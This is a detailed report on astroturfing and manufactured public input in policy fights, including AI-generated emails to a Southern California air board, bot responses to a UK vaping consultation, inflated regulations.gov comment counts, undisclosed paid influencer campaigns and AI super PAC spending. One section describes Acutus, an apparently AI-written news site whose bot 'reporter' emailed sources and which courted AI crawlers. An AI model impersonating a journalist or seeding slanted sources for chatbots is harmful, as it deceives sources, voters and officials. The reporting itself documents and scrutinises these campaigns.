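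Board members also had reasons to vote no that were unrelated to the emails. In the weeks before the meeting, Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor for the region, warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The threat was credible because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and trade groups were already suing the agency over a related rule for larger boilers. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes and the strain on the power grid. The people who made the effort to attend gave the board better evidence of public concern than any email did, although some of them had also heard the misleading claim that the rules were a mandate.

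Insiders at the agency told reporters that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. They may be right, since the vote was 7-5 and one changed vote would have produced a tie. But with such a narrow margin, almost any of these pressures could have been decisive, and the public record does not show which of them influenced which votes.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote that month, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. Prosecutors can demand CiviClick's records of who clicked on what, while the agency can only write to the senders and hope they answer.

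The officials' letter also covered a smaller campaign around San Francisco, where the Bay Area Air District plans to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters to the district on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business association. Ten people named as senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had sent nothing. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Eighty-five letters can look like a local outcry to a regional board, even though a congressional office would hardly notice them.

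Green's headline is about the roughly $150,000 that Chevron, the oil company, gave the council in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for. Takemura had already said in March that such emails were sent in 2025, so at least some of them came before the payment. Chevron is a member of the council and had a clear interest in the outcome, but this does not show that it paid for the letters.

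### The UK vaping consultation

The British case involved no forged names. In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about plans to create a "smokefree generation" and reduce vaping among young people. One question was about restricting the sale of disposable vapes. The department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as the work of bots.

The *Mirror* newspaper reported the rough proportion in 2024, according to the French anti-smoking site Génération Sans Tabac. The details came out in October 2026, when the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a short study in *Tobacco Control*, using the department's reports and data they had obtained through a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls their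 study the first peer-reviewed evidence of large-scale automation in a formal public health consultation.

The flagged responses were remarkably uniform. All but two of them answered only three questions, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports in its account of the study. More than 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the same number said they had heard about the consultation on social media. They would have reversed the result:

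| | Responses | View on restricting disposable vapes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as bots | 90,835 | More than 99.9% against |
| Treated as genuine | 27,921 | 79.6% in favour |
| All responses counted together | 118,756 | 81.3% against |

The last figure follows if the 20.4% of genuine respondents who did not support restrictions all opposed them. Adding these roughly 5,700 people to some 90,800 bots gives 96,500 responses, or 81.3% of the total.

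Officials excluded the flagged responses from their analysis, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The department says its controls "worked effectively in this case", but the flagged responses were easy to spot. According to its consultation report, many were copies of one another, arrived in rapid succession from just a few internet addresses, and contained combinations of answers that nobody could have produced by filling in the form by hand. A sender who had spread the entries over several weeks and followed a real respondent's path through the form would have been much harder to notice. Nobody can say how many carefully disguised fakes are among the 27,921 responses that passed the filter.

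Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification. The department refused their first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It refused a narrower request, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement, and then released only the content of the flagged responses, without the technical data that had led it to flag them. A large error still seems unlikely, because tens of thousands of real people would not all skip the same questions, even if they shared an opinion.

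The sender of the bot responses is unknown. Maani and Gilmore write that the data do not allow them to "attribute source, intent or commercial sponsorship". They add that the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and fits earlier efforts by the tobacco industry. They cite a British consultation on plain cigarette packaging in which organised campaigns supplied 665,989 of 668,433 responses. That comparison is weak evidence about who sent the bot responses, because real people can sign campaign responses. The question the bots were used to answer may be better evidence. The consultation that received the bot responses also proposed to ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards, a much larger threat to a cigarette company, but the bots were not used to answer that question. This suggests the sender made, sold or simply liked disposable vapes, though several tobacco companies also sell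 vapes.

Some headlines also went beyond the evidence by attributing the responses to AI, including *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) and the *Guardian*'s. Every flagged response consisted of multiple-choice answers with no written text. A short script that repeatedly ticks the same boxes could have produced them, and programmers could write such scripts long before language models existed. Nothing in the responses shows whether someone used AI to write the script. The study itself refers only to bots and automated responses.

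The 79.6% figure describes people who chose to answer a government consultation, many of whom probably had a professional or personal interest in smoking and vaping. Removing the bot responses corrected the count of these people, but the result still doesn't measure British public opinion.

### The regulations.gov counter

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count on an American regulatory docket by typing in a number. Most federal agencies take comments through regulations.gov, a website run by the General Services Administration (GSA). Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone who uploaded an attachment had to say whether it held the views of several people or organisations. A user who ticked "yes" could enter any number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added it to the public total. The question was presumably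 meant to let a group upload a petition with 5,000 signatures and have all of them counted, but nothing checked the number against the file.

Marcum and Haddad tested this on a docket about public land. The docket's total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. They became interested because journalists were citing 500,000 comments on a proposal to change federal grant rules, although the government had posted only about 165,000.

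They then took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025, and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. Most of the pairs were close. A few were not, and these are some of the widest gaps they list, along with the two dockets above and one from after the fix:

| Docket | Comments received, according to the site | Comments posted |
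|---|---|---|
| Public land (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 |
| Federal grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 |
| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 |
| Copyright royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 |
| Federal protection of waters (after the fix) | 121,798 | 2,095 |

It is hard to believe that 656,575 people had opinions about the maintenance of a single type of aircraft. Marcum and Haddad say they cannot prove that anyone inflated that number, but they cannot think of another explanation. Nobody knows who would have done it or why, and a prank or a typing error is as plausible as a campaign. A wide gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one representative letter for thousands of identical ones, and it posted 47 such letters for the waters rule.

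An inflated count could mislead people who see only the total, such as reporters and members of Congress, and a sponsor could cite it to them as a measure of public anger. An official who opened the docket would see that the comments were missing. GSA removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026 and rewrote the description of the count six days later. It did not correct the older totals, so the site still shows more than a million comments on the public land docket.

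### Have forged comments reached AI policy?

None of these cases was about AI policy, and there appears to be no public record of forged or automated comments being filed in large numbers in an AI docket. None of the outliers that Marcum and Haddad list is an AI docket. Tran and colleagues discarded many comments from federal AI proceedings, but that is not evidence of forgery, because they would also have discarded a sincere one-line comment.

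The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because floods like these take years to document. The net neutrality findings appeared four years after the comments, and Maani and Gilmore's study appeared three years after the consultation. If someone had flooded an AI docket in 2025, the public might well not know yet.

Even a small campaign could supply most of the comments in a docket. Tran and colleagues gathered about 340 comments per proceeding on average. If a vendor added 1,000 comments to a docket of that size, a twentieth of what CiviClick sent to Southern California, it would supply three-quarters of the total. At the price the broadband industry paid in 2017, those comments would cost about $500.

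## Paid influencers and manufactured news

A forged comment misleads the agency that receives it but doesn't change public opinion. A sponsor who wants people to choose to write to Congress, or to answer a pollster differently, has to persuade them first. A company with an obvious stake will find this hard because people discount what it says about the rules for its own products. People listen more readily to influencers they already follow and to news reports, so a sponsor can pay for those instead.

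Others used these methods before the AI industry's backers did. In June 2023 about a dozen young conservative influencers met in Fort Worth, Texas, and then urged their followers to support Ken Paxton, the state's impeached attorney general, and a film about human trafficking. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that the event's sponsor, Influenceable, recruits influencers like them to promote films and political campaigns without disclosing the business relationship. Manufactured local news goes back further. GBH News (2025) looked into Metric Media, which claims to have more than 1,300 local news sites but doesn't name anyone in charge. Several journalism researchers tie it to Brian Timpone, whose earlier company, Journatic, was criticized in 2012 for having low-paid writers in the Philippines cover American communities under fake bylines.

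### What a sponsor buys from a messenger

Lyon and Maxwell's point about letters also applies to influencers. A woman who posts about packed lunches risks losing followers when she brings up politics, so followers can reasonably conclude that the subject matters to her if she does it anyway. If a sponsor pays her enough to cover that risk, she may post even if she doesn't care about the subject. Followers who don't know about the payment still take the post as a sign that she does.

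The sponsor can save money by approaching influencers who already partly agree with its message. Some would say they believe all of it, and that may well be true. But even when influencers are sincere, their followers don't learn why they raised the subject that week, or why dozens of others did so at the same time.

### Build American AI's lifestyle creators

In spring 2026 an influencer marketing agency called SM4 offered work to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. The client was Build American AI, the dark-money group with the long list of "grassroots" supporters. Lorenz reported the campaign in *WIRED* in May, after several other creators confirmed that they had received similar approaches.

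Marketing agencies were offering fees such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video, according to extracts from Lorenz's report in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a statement from a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The money and the message passed through several hands before they reached anyone's phone:

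| Link in the chain | In this campaign | What the public could learn about the money |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others | Federal records list their gifts to the super PAC |
| Super PAC | Leading the Future | Federal records show $500,000 going on to the nonprofit by the end of 2025 |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | It does not have to name its donors |
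| Agency | SM4 | Its role came out in *WIRED* |
| Creators | Lifestyle influencers | Two known posts carried an "ad" label but no sponsor's name |

IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases. In the first, creators praised American AI in ordinary posts about family routines and productivity. In early April, an influencer who covers children's sports explained how AI kept her organised and said the country should keep building it at home. A motherhood influencer told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would help create jobs.

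The second phase was about China. In a sample script, the creator says she has "just learned" how hard China is trying to overtake the United States in AI. She adds that if China succeeds, it might get her children's personal data and take American jobs. The agencies encouraged creators to deliver such lines while cooking or looking after their children.

People can reasonably worry about Chinese AI, and an advertisement in the sponsor's own name could have made the same argument. But it could not have included the script's personal discovery, which a creator would present to her followers as a moment from her own life even though a client had written it. Some creators turned the work down because they disliked the heavy focus on China or did not want to turn lifestyle posts into political messages, so bringing up politics evidently did have drawbacks for them.

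Both April posts were labelled as advertising, but neither influencer named the advertiser. Such labels may partly satisfy the rules on paid endorsements, but they do little to help followers judge the message. Someone who sees "ad" on a video about getting organised will probably assume that an app company paid for it.

The missing name mattered more because the campaign was aimed partly at left-leaning viewers. In its briefing for creators, Build American AI said it wanted to move beyond "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" accounts to left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and male lifestyle influencers. A Republican operative replied when Lorenz asked about the left-leaning content. Greg and Anna Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025 and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI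 Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. Many left-leaning viewers would have wanted to know this before deciding how much weight to give the message.

Lorenz's reporting documents the offers, the scripts and a few posts, but not how many creators accepted the China work or how many people watched the resulting posts. At $5,000 a post, an account with 412,000 followers would cost a sponsor a little over one cent per follower, compared with roughly a dollar for each name on Build American AI's supporter list. Nobody has said what the motherhood influencer earned, though, and a follower who scrolls past a video is worth much less to a campaign than a person who gives it an email address.

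### Whose money was it?

OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had not given either group money or other support. In its June statement on political advocacy, OpenAI added that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations".

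Obsolete argues that this separation is mostly for show. It points to a *WIRED* report that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane said he was not involved in running it and had offered it no feedback since its launch. In June, Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a *Transformer* reporter. OpenAI again denied being a funder.

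Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says congressional offices use "OpenAI wants" all the time to describe what Leading the Future wants. Public records cannot settle whether OpenAI itself gave money, because Build American AI can keep its donors secret. The Tech Oversight Project's headline calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-funded", but the statement beneath it shows no payment from OpenAI or Palantir, a data analysis company. IBTimes UK more carefully refers to investors and executives with links to such companies.

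Whether the money came from OpenAI or from its president matters a good deal to the company, which would have made a false statement if the money were its own. It matters less to someone watching a video about packed lunches, because either way the people behind the message had a large stake in how governments regulate AI.

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called The Midas Project, have since connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts: "Doomers are dumb", which mocks people who fear AI, and "John Doomer", which poses as one of them. Two weeks before an attack on the property of OpenAI's Sam Altman, "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". If Build American AI was behind both accounts, it was inventing an extreme opponent as well as friendly voices, and anyone who took "John Doomer" for a typical critic would think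 worse of the real ones. However, Obsolete's account gives the conclusion without the evidence for it, and a "connection" could mean anything from a paid operator to one enthusiastic employee.

### Urban Legend's tracked links

Much of what is known about these campaigns comes from Model Republic, which published the two investigations that follow. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* explains that Model Republic is run by The Midas Project, an advocacy group and persistent critic of OpenAI. Johnston believes that OpenAI's political allies have used an anonymous account to attack him. A reader commenting under one of his articles complained that Model Republic's "about" page did not name an author, and suggested that it disclose its funding sources. That is a fair request, though the evidence in both investigations consists largely of public web pages that anyone could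 check.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November 2026, identifies more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" taken money to promote articles about AI over more than a year. Their links passed through a tracking address that Model Republic ties to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. The firm's 2023 contract terms promised creators a fee for each "conversion", which could be a click, a sign-up or a donation. One of the influencers publicly shared a referral link to the firm, inviting followers to become paid influencers.

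The tracked links are well documented and make it very probable that Urban Legend ran the campaigns. Model Republic infers from the links and the contract that the creators earned money from these particular posts. Almost none of the posts mentioned a sponsor. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Model Republic found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, each promoting a different page. The most common messages attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's policy on China and chips, including sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 AI chip to Chinese buyers. Most of the others opposed regulation in some way, but three promoted articles urged caution about AI.

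It is hard to attribute all these campaigns to a single sponsor. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, whose parent super PAC relies heavily on the president of OpenAI, but other campaigns run through Urban Legend attacked OpenAI. The messages about China also conflicted. In the spring, Build American AI's lifestyle creators were supposed to warn mothers about China catching up, while Urban Legend's influencers were telling conservatives that selling China powerful chips would secure American dominance. The simplest explanation is that Urban Legend sells access to its influencers to many clients, even if they disagree with one another. Most of the 8,000 or more posts that Model Republic traced had nothing to do with AI.

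Creators whose fees depend on clicks earn money by promoting whatever their audience will click on, so they don't need to hold a consistent view. A creator could promote an attack on an AI company one week and a defence of the industry the next, and be paid for both.

Some of the articles behind the links also look like paid work. The campaigns promoted five articles on Trending Politics, a conservative site, which had filed four of them as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". The site Lyceum launched in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial it ran in its first two months matched an Urban Legend campaign. Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours. None of the three sites answered Model Republic's questions.

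A careful follower might click through to an article to check an influencer's claim. If the same sponsor paid for both the post and the article, the follower would read the same argument twice and might well take the second as confirmation.

The clients remain unknown. Nvidia gained from several campaigns, which promoted the company's letter on open-weight AI (models that anyone can download), an interview with its co-founder Jensen Huang, and the chip sales. That gives Nvidia a motive but doesn't show that it paid. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group with ties to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, partly because they promoted articles by one of the group's advisers, Jordan Schachtel. The group may have paid to circulate those articles, but someone else who liked them could also have done so.

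The campaigns' reach is just as uncertain. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports 14 million followers, an average of about 175,000 for each of 80 accounts, and omits Model Republic's "likely" from its headline. If the figure is a simple total, a person who follows ten of these influencers is counted ten times. Many followers never see a given post, and reposts can carry it to people who follow none of the accounts. The number of clicks would be more informative, but only Urban Legend and its clients have it.

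An earlier episode suggests how such posts could reach officials as well as voters. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill that would put exports of advanced AI chips to hostile countries through a review like the one for arms sales, and several Republican committee chairs supported it. On 14 January 2026, Trump formally approved the H200 sales. The next day, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, many conservative influencers began attacking the bill in such similar terms that they seemed to be working from one script.

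Similar wording is weaker evidence of payment than a tracked link, because a president's supporters often rally behind a decision the day after he announces it and copy each other's arguments. But a Republican legislator who opened X that week could easily have concluded that the party's voters were angry about chip exports, a subject few voters follow. If somebody paid for the posts, the legislator would have mistaken a sponsored campaign for public opinion, much as an official does with a flood of sponsored mail.

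### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, who wanted a comment for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already gave the article's full title, framed the issue in loaded terms and offered only written questions and answers. It came from The Wire by Acutus, a publication that described its work as "independent reporting". Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who could find no trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus.

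Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found that Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any reporters or editors. AI-detection software classified 69% of them as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code included a button for generating a draft and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the operators published them anyway.

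This is strong evidence that AI wrote most of the site. Johnston also concludes that Michael Chen was an AI agent, a program that sends messages and handles replies on its own. The code makes that likely, although a person could have pasted AI-written text into an email and signed it with an invented name. Either way, people who answered Acutus misunderstood whom they were helping. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the site his views on hiring and told his LinkedIn contacts that the site was the work of "a number of independent journalists". The article quoting him appeared eight days before a bill on the same subject went to the floor of the House of Representatives.

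About 15% of the articles (roughly fourteen) dealt with AI. They criticised Anthropic, attacked both Democratic and Republican states for regulating AI, and blamed journalists and activists for recent violence against OpenAI. The rest covered a mix of unrelated subjects. Johnston judged that more than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy for clients ranging from drug companies to Republican Senate candidates. This range of interests would be odd for a newspaper but might fit a public relations firm.

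His case that the trail leads to Leading the Future has several steps, and each has its own weakness:

| Step | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm, runs Acutus | Its president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site; one article quotes him as an expert; the coverage often suits his clients | Novus may have been a customer of the site and not its operator |
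| Novus works for Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy | Novus lists it as a client | What the work was |
| Targeted Victory is close to Leading the Future | The consultancy's chief executive co-founded the super PAC | The consultancy has other clients |
| Acutus served Leading the Future | Its AI articles made the super PAC's arguments | Many other people make the same arguments |

This evidence alone only suggests a connection, but Leading the Future's response strengthened the case for one. The super PAC said that it had not known of Acutus before the article and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor" appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge. It said it had ended the vendor's engagement. In its statement, it did not identify the vendor or the articles the vendor was responsible for, or say whether the work was for Leading the Future or another client.

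Johnston wrote only that the super PAC, Leading the Future, "appears" to be funding the site. About ten days later, the Tech Oversight Project stated as fact that Leading the Future was behind the site. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* kept closer to the evidence and attributed the connection to Johnston, but its headline still called Leading the Future an OpenAI super PAC. OpenAI denies any part in running or funding the super PAC.

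### Does a site without readers matter?

Plagiarism Today calls Acutus "a dismal failure". The site drew almost no visitors and hardly any attention on social media, and it published nothing new after Johnston exposed it. On this view, the site was a clumsy experiment, and sponsors who want to sway opinion will do better with images and videos on social media.

This is surely right about how many people Acutus persuaded, but a reporter's email can have an effect before anyone reads the article. One Acutus piece attacked John Sherman, a broadcaster who warns about the dangers of AI, for remarks on his podcast about people burning down data centres. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's separate video business and said it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. It reported that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer did. Sherman could have lost business because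 of those emails even if nobody read the article. However, the client may have left earlier for unrelated reasons, and Acutus is the only source for its reply.

The site's operators also seem to have wanted machines to read it. They gave AI companies' web crawlers (programs that collect pages) broad permission to copy the site, and added a file that described it to language models as "independent journalism". If a chatbot or search engine used the articles to answer a question, Acutus could influence people who had never heard of it. The operators also offered every article free to other publishers.

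How likely this is depends on the question. Thousands of pages discuss whether AI is dangerous, so 94 articles from an obscure site would make no noticeable difference to an answer. Far fewer discuss a particular bill in Tennessee, and a chatbot that searches the web for that bill might find only half a dozen. If one of them came from Acutus, it could supply a good part of the answer. The person asking might be a voter or a legislative assistant preparing a briefing on short notice.

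There is little evidence that this happened with Acutus. Permission to copy a site doesn't mean that anyone used the copy, and Johnston doesn't report a chatbot repeating an Acutus article. His Google searches for Acutus found little except the site itself. That suggests Google had indexed the site, so a chatbot with a search tool could in principle have found it. But the results also suggest that hardly anyone had linked to it, and search engines tend to rank such pages low. A researcher could test the idea with little effort by asking several chatbots about the narrow subjects that Acutus covered and checking which sources they cite.

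A more patient sponsor could run many sites instead of one. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted 277 AI-generated spam news sites in June 2023 and now tracks more than 3,700, according to Plagiarism Today. Journatic needed low-paid writers to fill its pages, while Acutus apparently needed almost no human labor. If ten such sites carried the same story about a state bill, a chatbot or a hurried staff assistant might treat them as ten independent sources, much as a board member could have misread the copied letters from Southern California's cities.

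## Election spending and ballot measures

Votes are much harder to fake than comments or bylines, because each one comes from a real voter and election officials count it once. But a ballot offers only a few names or a yes-or-no choice, so others have to infer what voters meant about policy. A sponsor can make that harder without tampering with ballots by paying for advertisements about some other subject, scaring candidates out of taking a position before the vote, or writing the ballot question itself.

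### Proposition 22

In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates asked California voters to exempt them from a labour law. The law, which took effect that January, made it difficult for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, sick pay or unemployment insurance. Under the companies' measure, Proposition 22, drivers for ride and delivery apps would stay contractors but get some new benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on trips and, if they drove enough hours, help with health insurance.

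The companies put more than $200 million into the campaign, about ten times what the opposing unions put in. Their advertisements showed drivers who wanted to choose their own hours and warned that rides would become scarcer and more expensive if the measure failed. Uber and Lyft also sent campaign messages through their own apps. Nearly 59% of voters approved the measure, and the companies spent about $20 per yes vote.

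The advertisements had to name their main funders, and voters could read in the official ballot title that the measure exempted app companies from providing employee benefits, so the campaign wasn't astroturfing. The yes votes are harder to interpret because the companies had put the exemption and the new benefits into one question. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 35 want the exemption, 25 dislike it but want drivers to have the guaranteed pay and see no other way to get it, and 40 vote no. The measure would pass by 60 to 40, although 65 voters would have rejected the exemption on its own.

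Nobody can tell from the real result how many Californians were like those 25. A legislator could have found out by polling on each part separately, but could have done little with the answer, because the companies had also written the measure to require a seven-eighths majority in both houses for most changes. The measure on children and chatbots that OpenAI later withdrew had a similar but lower requirement of two-thirds, which one of its critics complained about.

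### Fairshake

A ballot measure settles one policy in one state, but cryptocurrency companies wanted a friendlier Congress. They and their investors funded Fairshake, a super PAC with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that the industry's super PACs spent more than $130 million on the 2024 general elections. About $40 million went toward replacing Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and critic of crypto, with the Republican Bernie Moreno. The advertisements promoted Moreno on subjects other than crypto.

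When Brown lost, Fairshake took the credit almost at once, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Its claim is doubtful, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day and Brown lost by less than four. But other members of Congress could not be sure that Fairshake's spending hadn't decided the race, and few would have wanted to risk their own seats to find out.

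The next year Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of the spending. Some of the lawmakers helped by crypto money voted for it, but Fairshake had chosen them partly because they already seemed friendly to the industry.

The AI industry's backers hired some of the same people as the crypto industry. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes an AI policy questionnaire that Build American AI sent to candidates. The questionnaire suggested that the group might grade politicians, as Stand With Crypto had.

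### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Three sponsors account for most of the known money. The totals below come from the groups' own announcements or plans, so they are larger than the amounts reported in filings at the time.

| Network | Announced money | Largest known donors | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with Think Big (for Democrats) and American Mission (for Republicans) | $140 million raised by April 2026 | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | One national framework for AI, with light rules |
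| Public First, with Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans) | $80 million raised by the end of June 2026 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, and state laws kept in force unless Congress passes adequate ones |
| Meta's super PACs | $65 million planned | Meta | Influence over state AI policy |

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from the Brockmans. The group told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reports just over $50 million for the same period. The gap could be due to promised money that had not yet arrived, or to money that went to Build American AI instead of the super PAC.

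Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Public First's money is harder to trace in another way. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action. A spokesman for the group said the money could be used only to educate the public about AI policy. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports from federal filings that Public First Action also gave nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC in the second quarter of the year. If Anthropic's restriction held, that $10 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Even with the restriction, paying for educational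 work with Anthropic's money leaves the group more of its other money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million that could go to elections.

Meta concentrated on the states. The Texas Tribune reports that one of Meta's committees spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for the legislature and other state offices. It also notes that Meta owns data centres in Texas and that the legislature was preparing to debate them. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports the $65 million plan and says Leading the Future entered governors' races, with a $5 million pledge in Florida and $800,000 in Kansas. National totals for AI spending usually cover only Congress, so they omit these state races.

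The two large networks disagree less than their advertisements against each other suggest. Both told CNBC they wanted some guardrails, and both favour protecting children online. Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposed state laws as such, and Public First Action's Brad Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. They differ on how much Congress should have to enact before it overrides the states, and a voter choosing between two candidates can't express a view on that.

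Some candidates could have suited either network. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican, received about $234,000 in support from Public First's Republican arm. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and looked forward to writing President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asked Congress to override many state AI laws, which is Leading the Future's main goal.

### Advertisements about everything else

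Voters seldom learned any of this from the advertisements. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* found no mention of AI in the ads for the year's first primaries. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Think Big praised two Illinois Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) gives several examples, including an Oregon advertisement that said a Democrat was "standing up to big pharma". The Texas Tribune found that most of the networks' advertisements didn't refer to AI explicitly. None of these reports includes a full count.

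Carson told NBC News that AI isn't the first thing on voters' minds, which is a reasonable explanation. In a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. Campaigners on Israel, crypto and the environment also advertise on whatever voters care about most, and a super PAC that wants its candidate to win has good reason to do the same.

Election spending can distort public input when someone treats the resulting win as a verdict on AI. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina, with advertisements about immigration raids and holding Trump to account. Her district was arguing about a proposed data centre at the time. Foushee said that she didn't support it personally but trusted local officials to decide, while her challenger, Nida Allam, wanted a moratorium and attacked her for having AI money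 behind her. Foushee won, which Public First could present as support for AI safety and a developer could present as a defeat for the moratorium. But the result is evidence of voters' views on AI only if it would have been less likely had they held different views. Many people in the district probably voted on immigration or on Trump and would have voted the same way whatever they thought about AI.

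Voters also can't easily tell from the committees' names that AI is involved. Someone who sees "Jobs and Democracy PAC" at the end of an advertisement can look up its donors in federal records, but has little reason to suspect a connection to AI.

### Alex Bores in Manhattan

One primary did involve a long public argument about AI. In October 2025 Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, entered the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, a safe seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI developers publish their safety measures and report serious incidents. Leading the Future chose him as its first target.

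An early advertisement focused openly on policy, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Later ones attacked Bores's character. Think Big told voters that his "tech company works for ICE", the federal immigration police. The company was Palantir, which Bores says he left because of its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir. Another advertisement said that a super PAC funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022, and asked whether someone like that should shape AI safety for children.

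Public First answered that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat. It also ran advertisements praising Bores for writing the RAISE Act, so in this case voters did hear about the sponsor's real concern, AI regulation.

| Spender | Main funders | Purpose | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, the Brockmans | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
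| Public First's network | Public First Action and AI company staff | For Bores | $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen | For Bores | $2 million by mid-June |
| Dream NYC | An Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee | For Bores | $1.7 million by mid-June |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | Bloomberg, the city's former mayor | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

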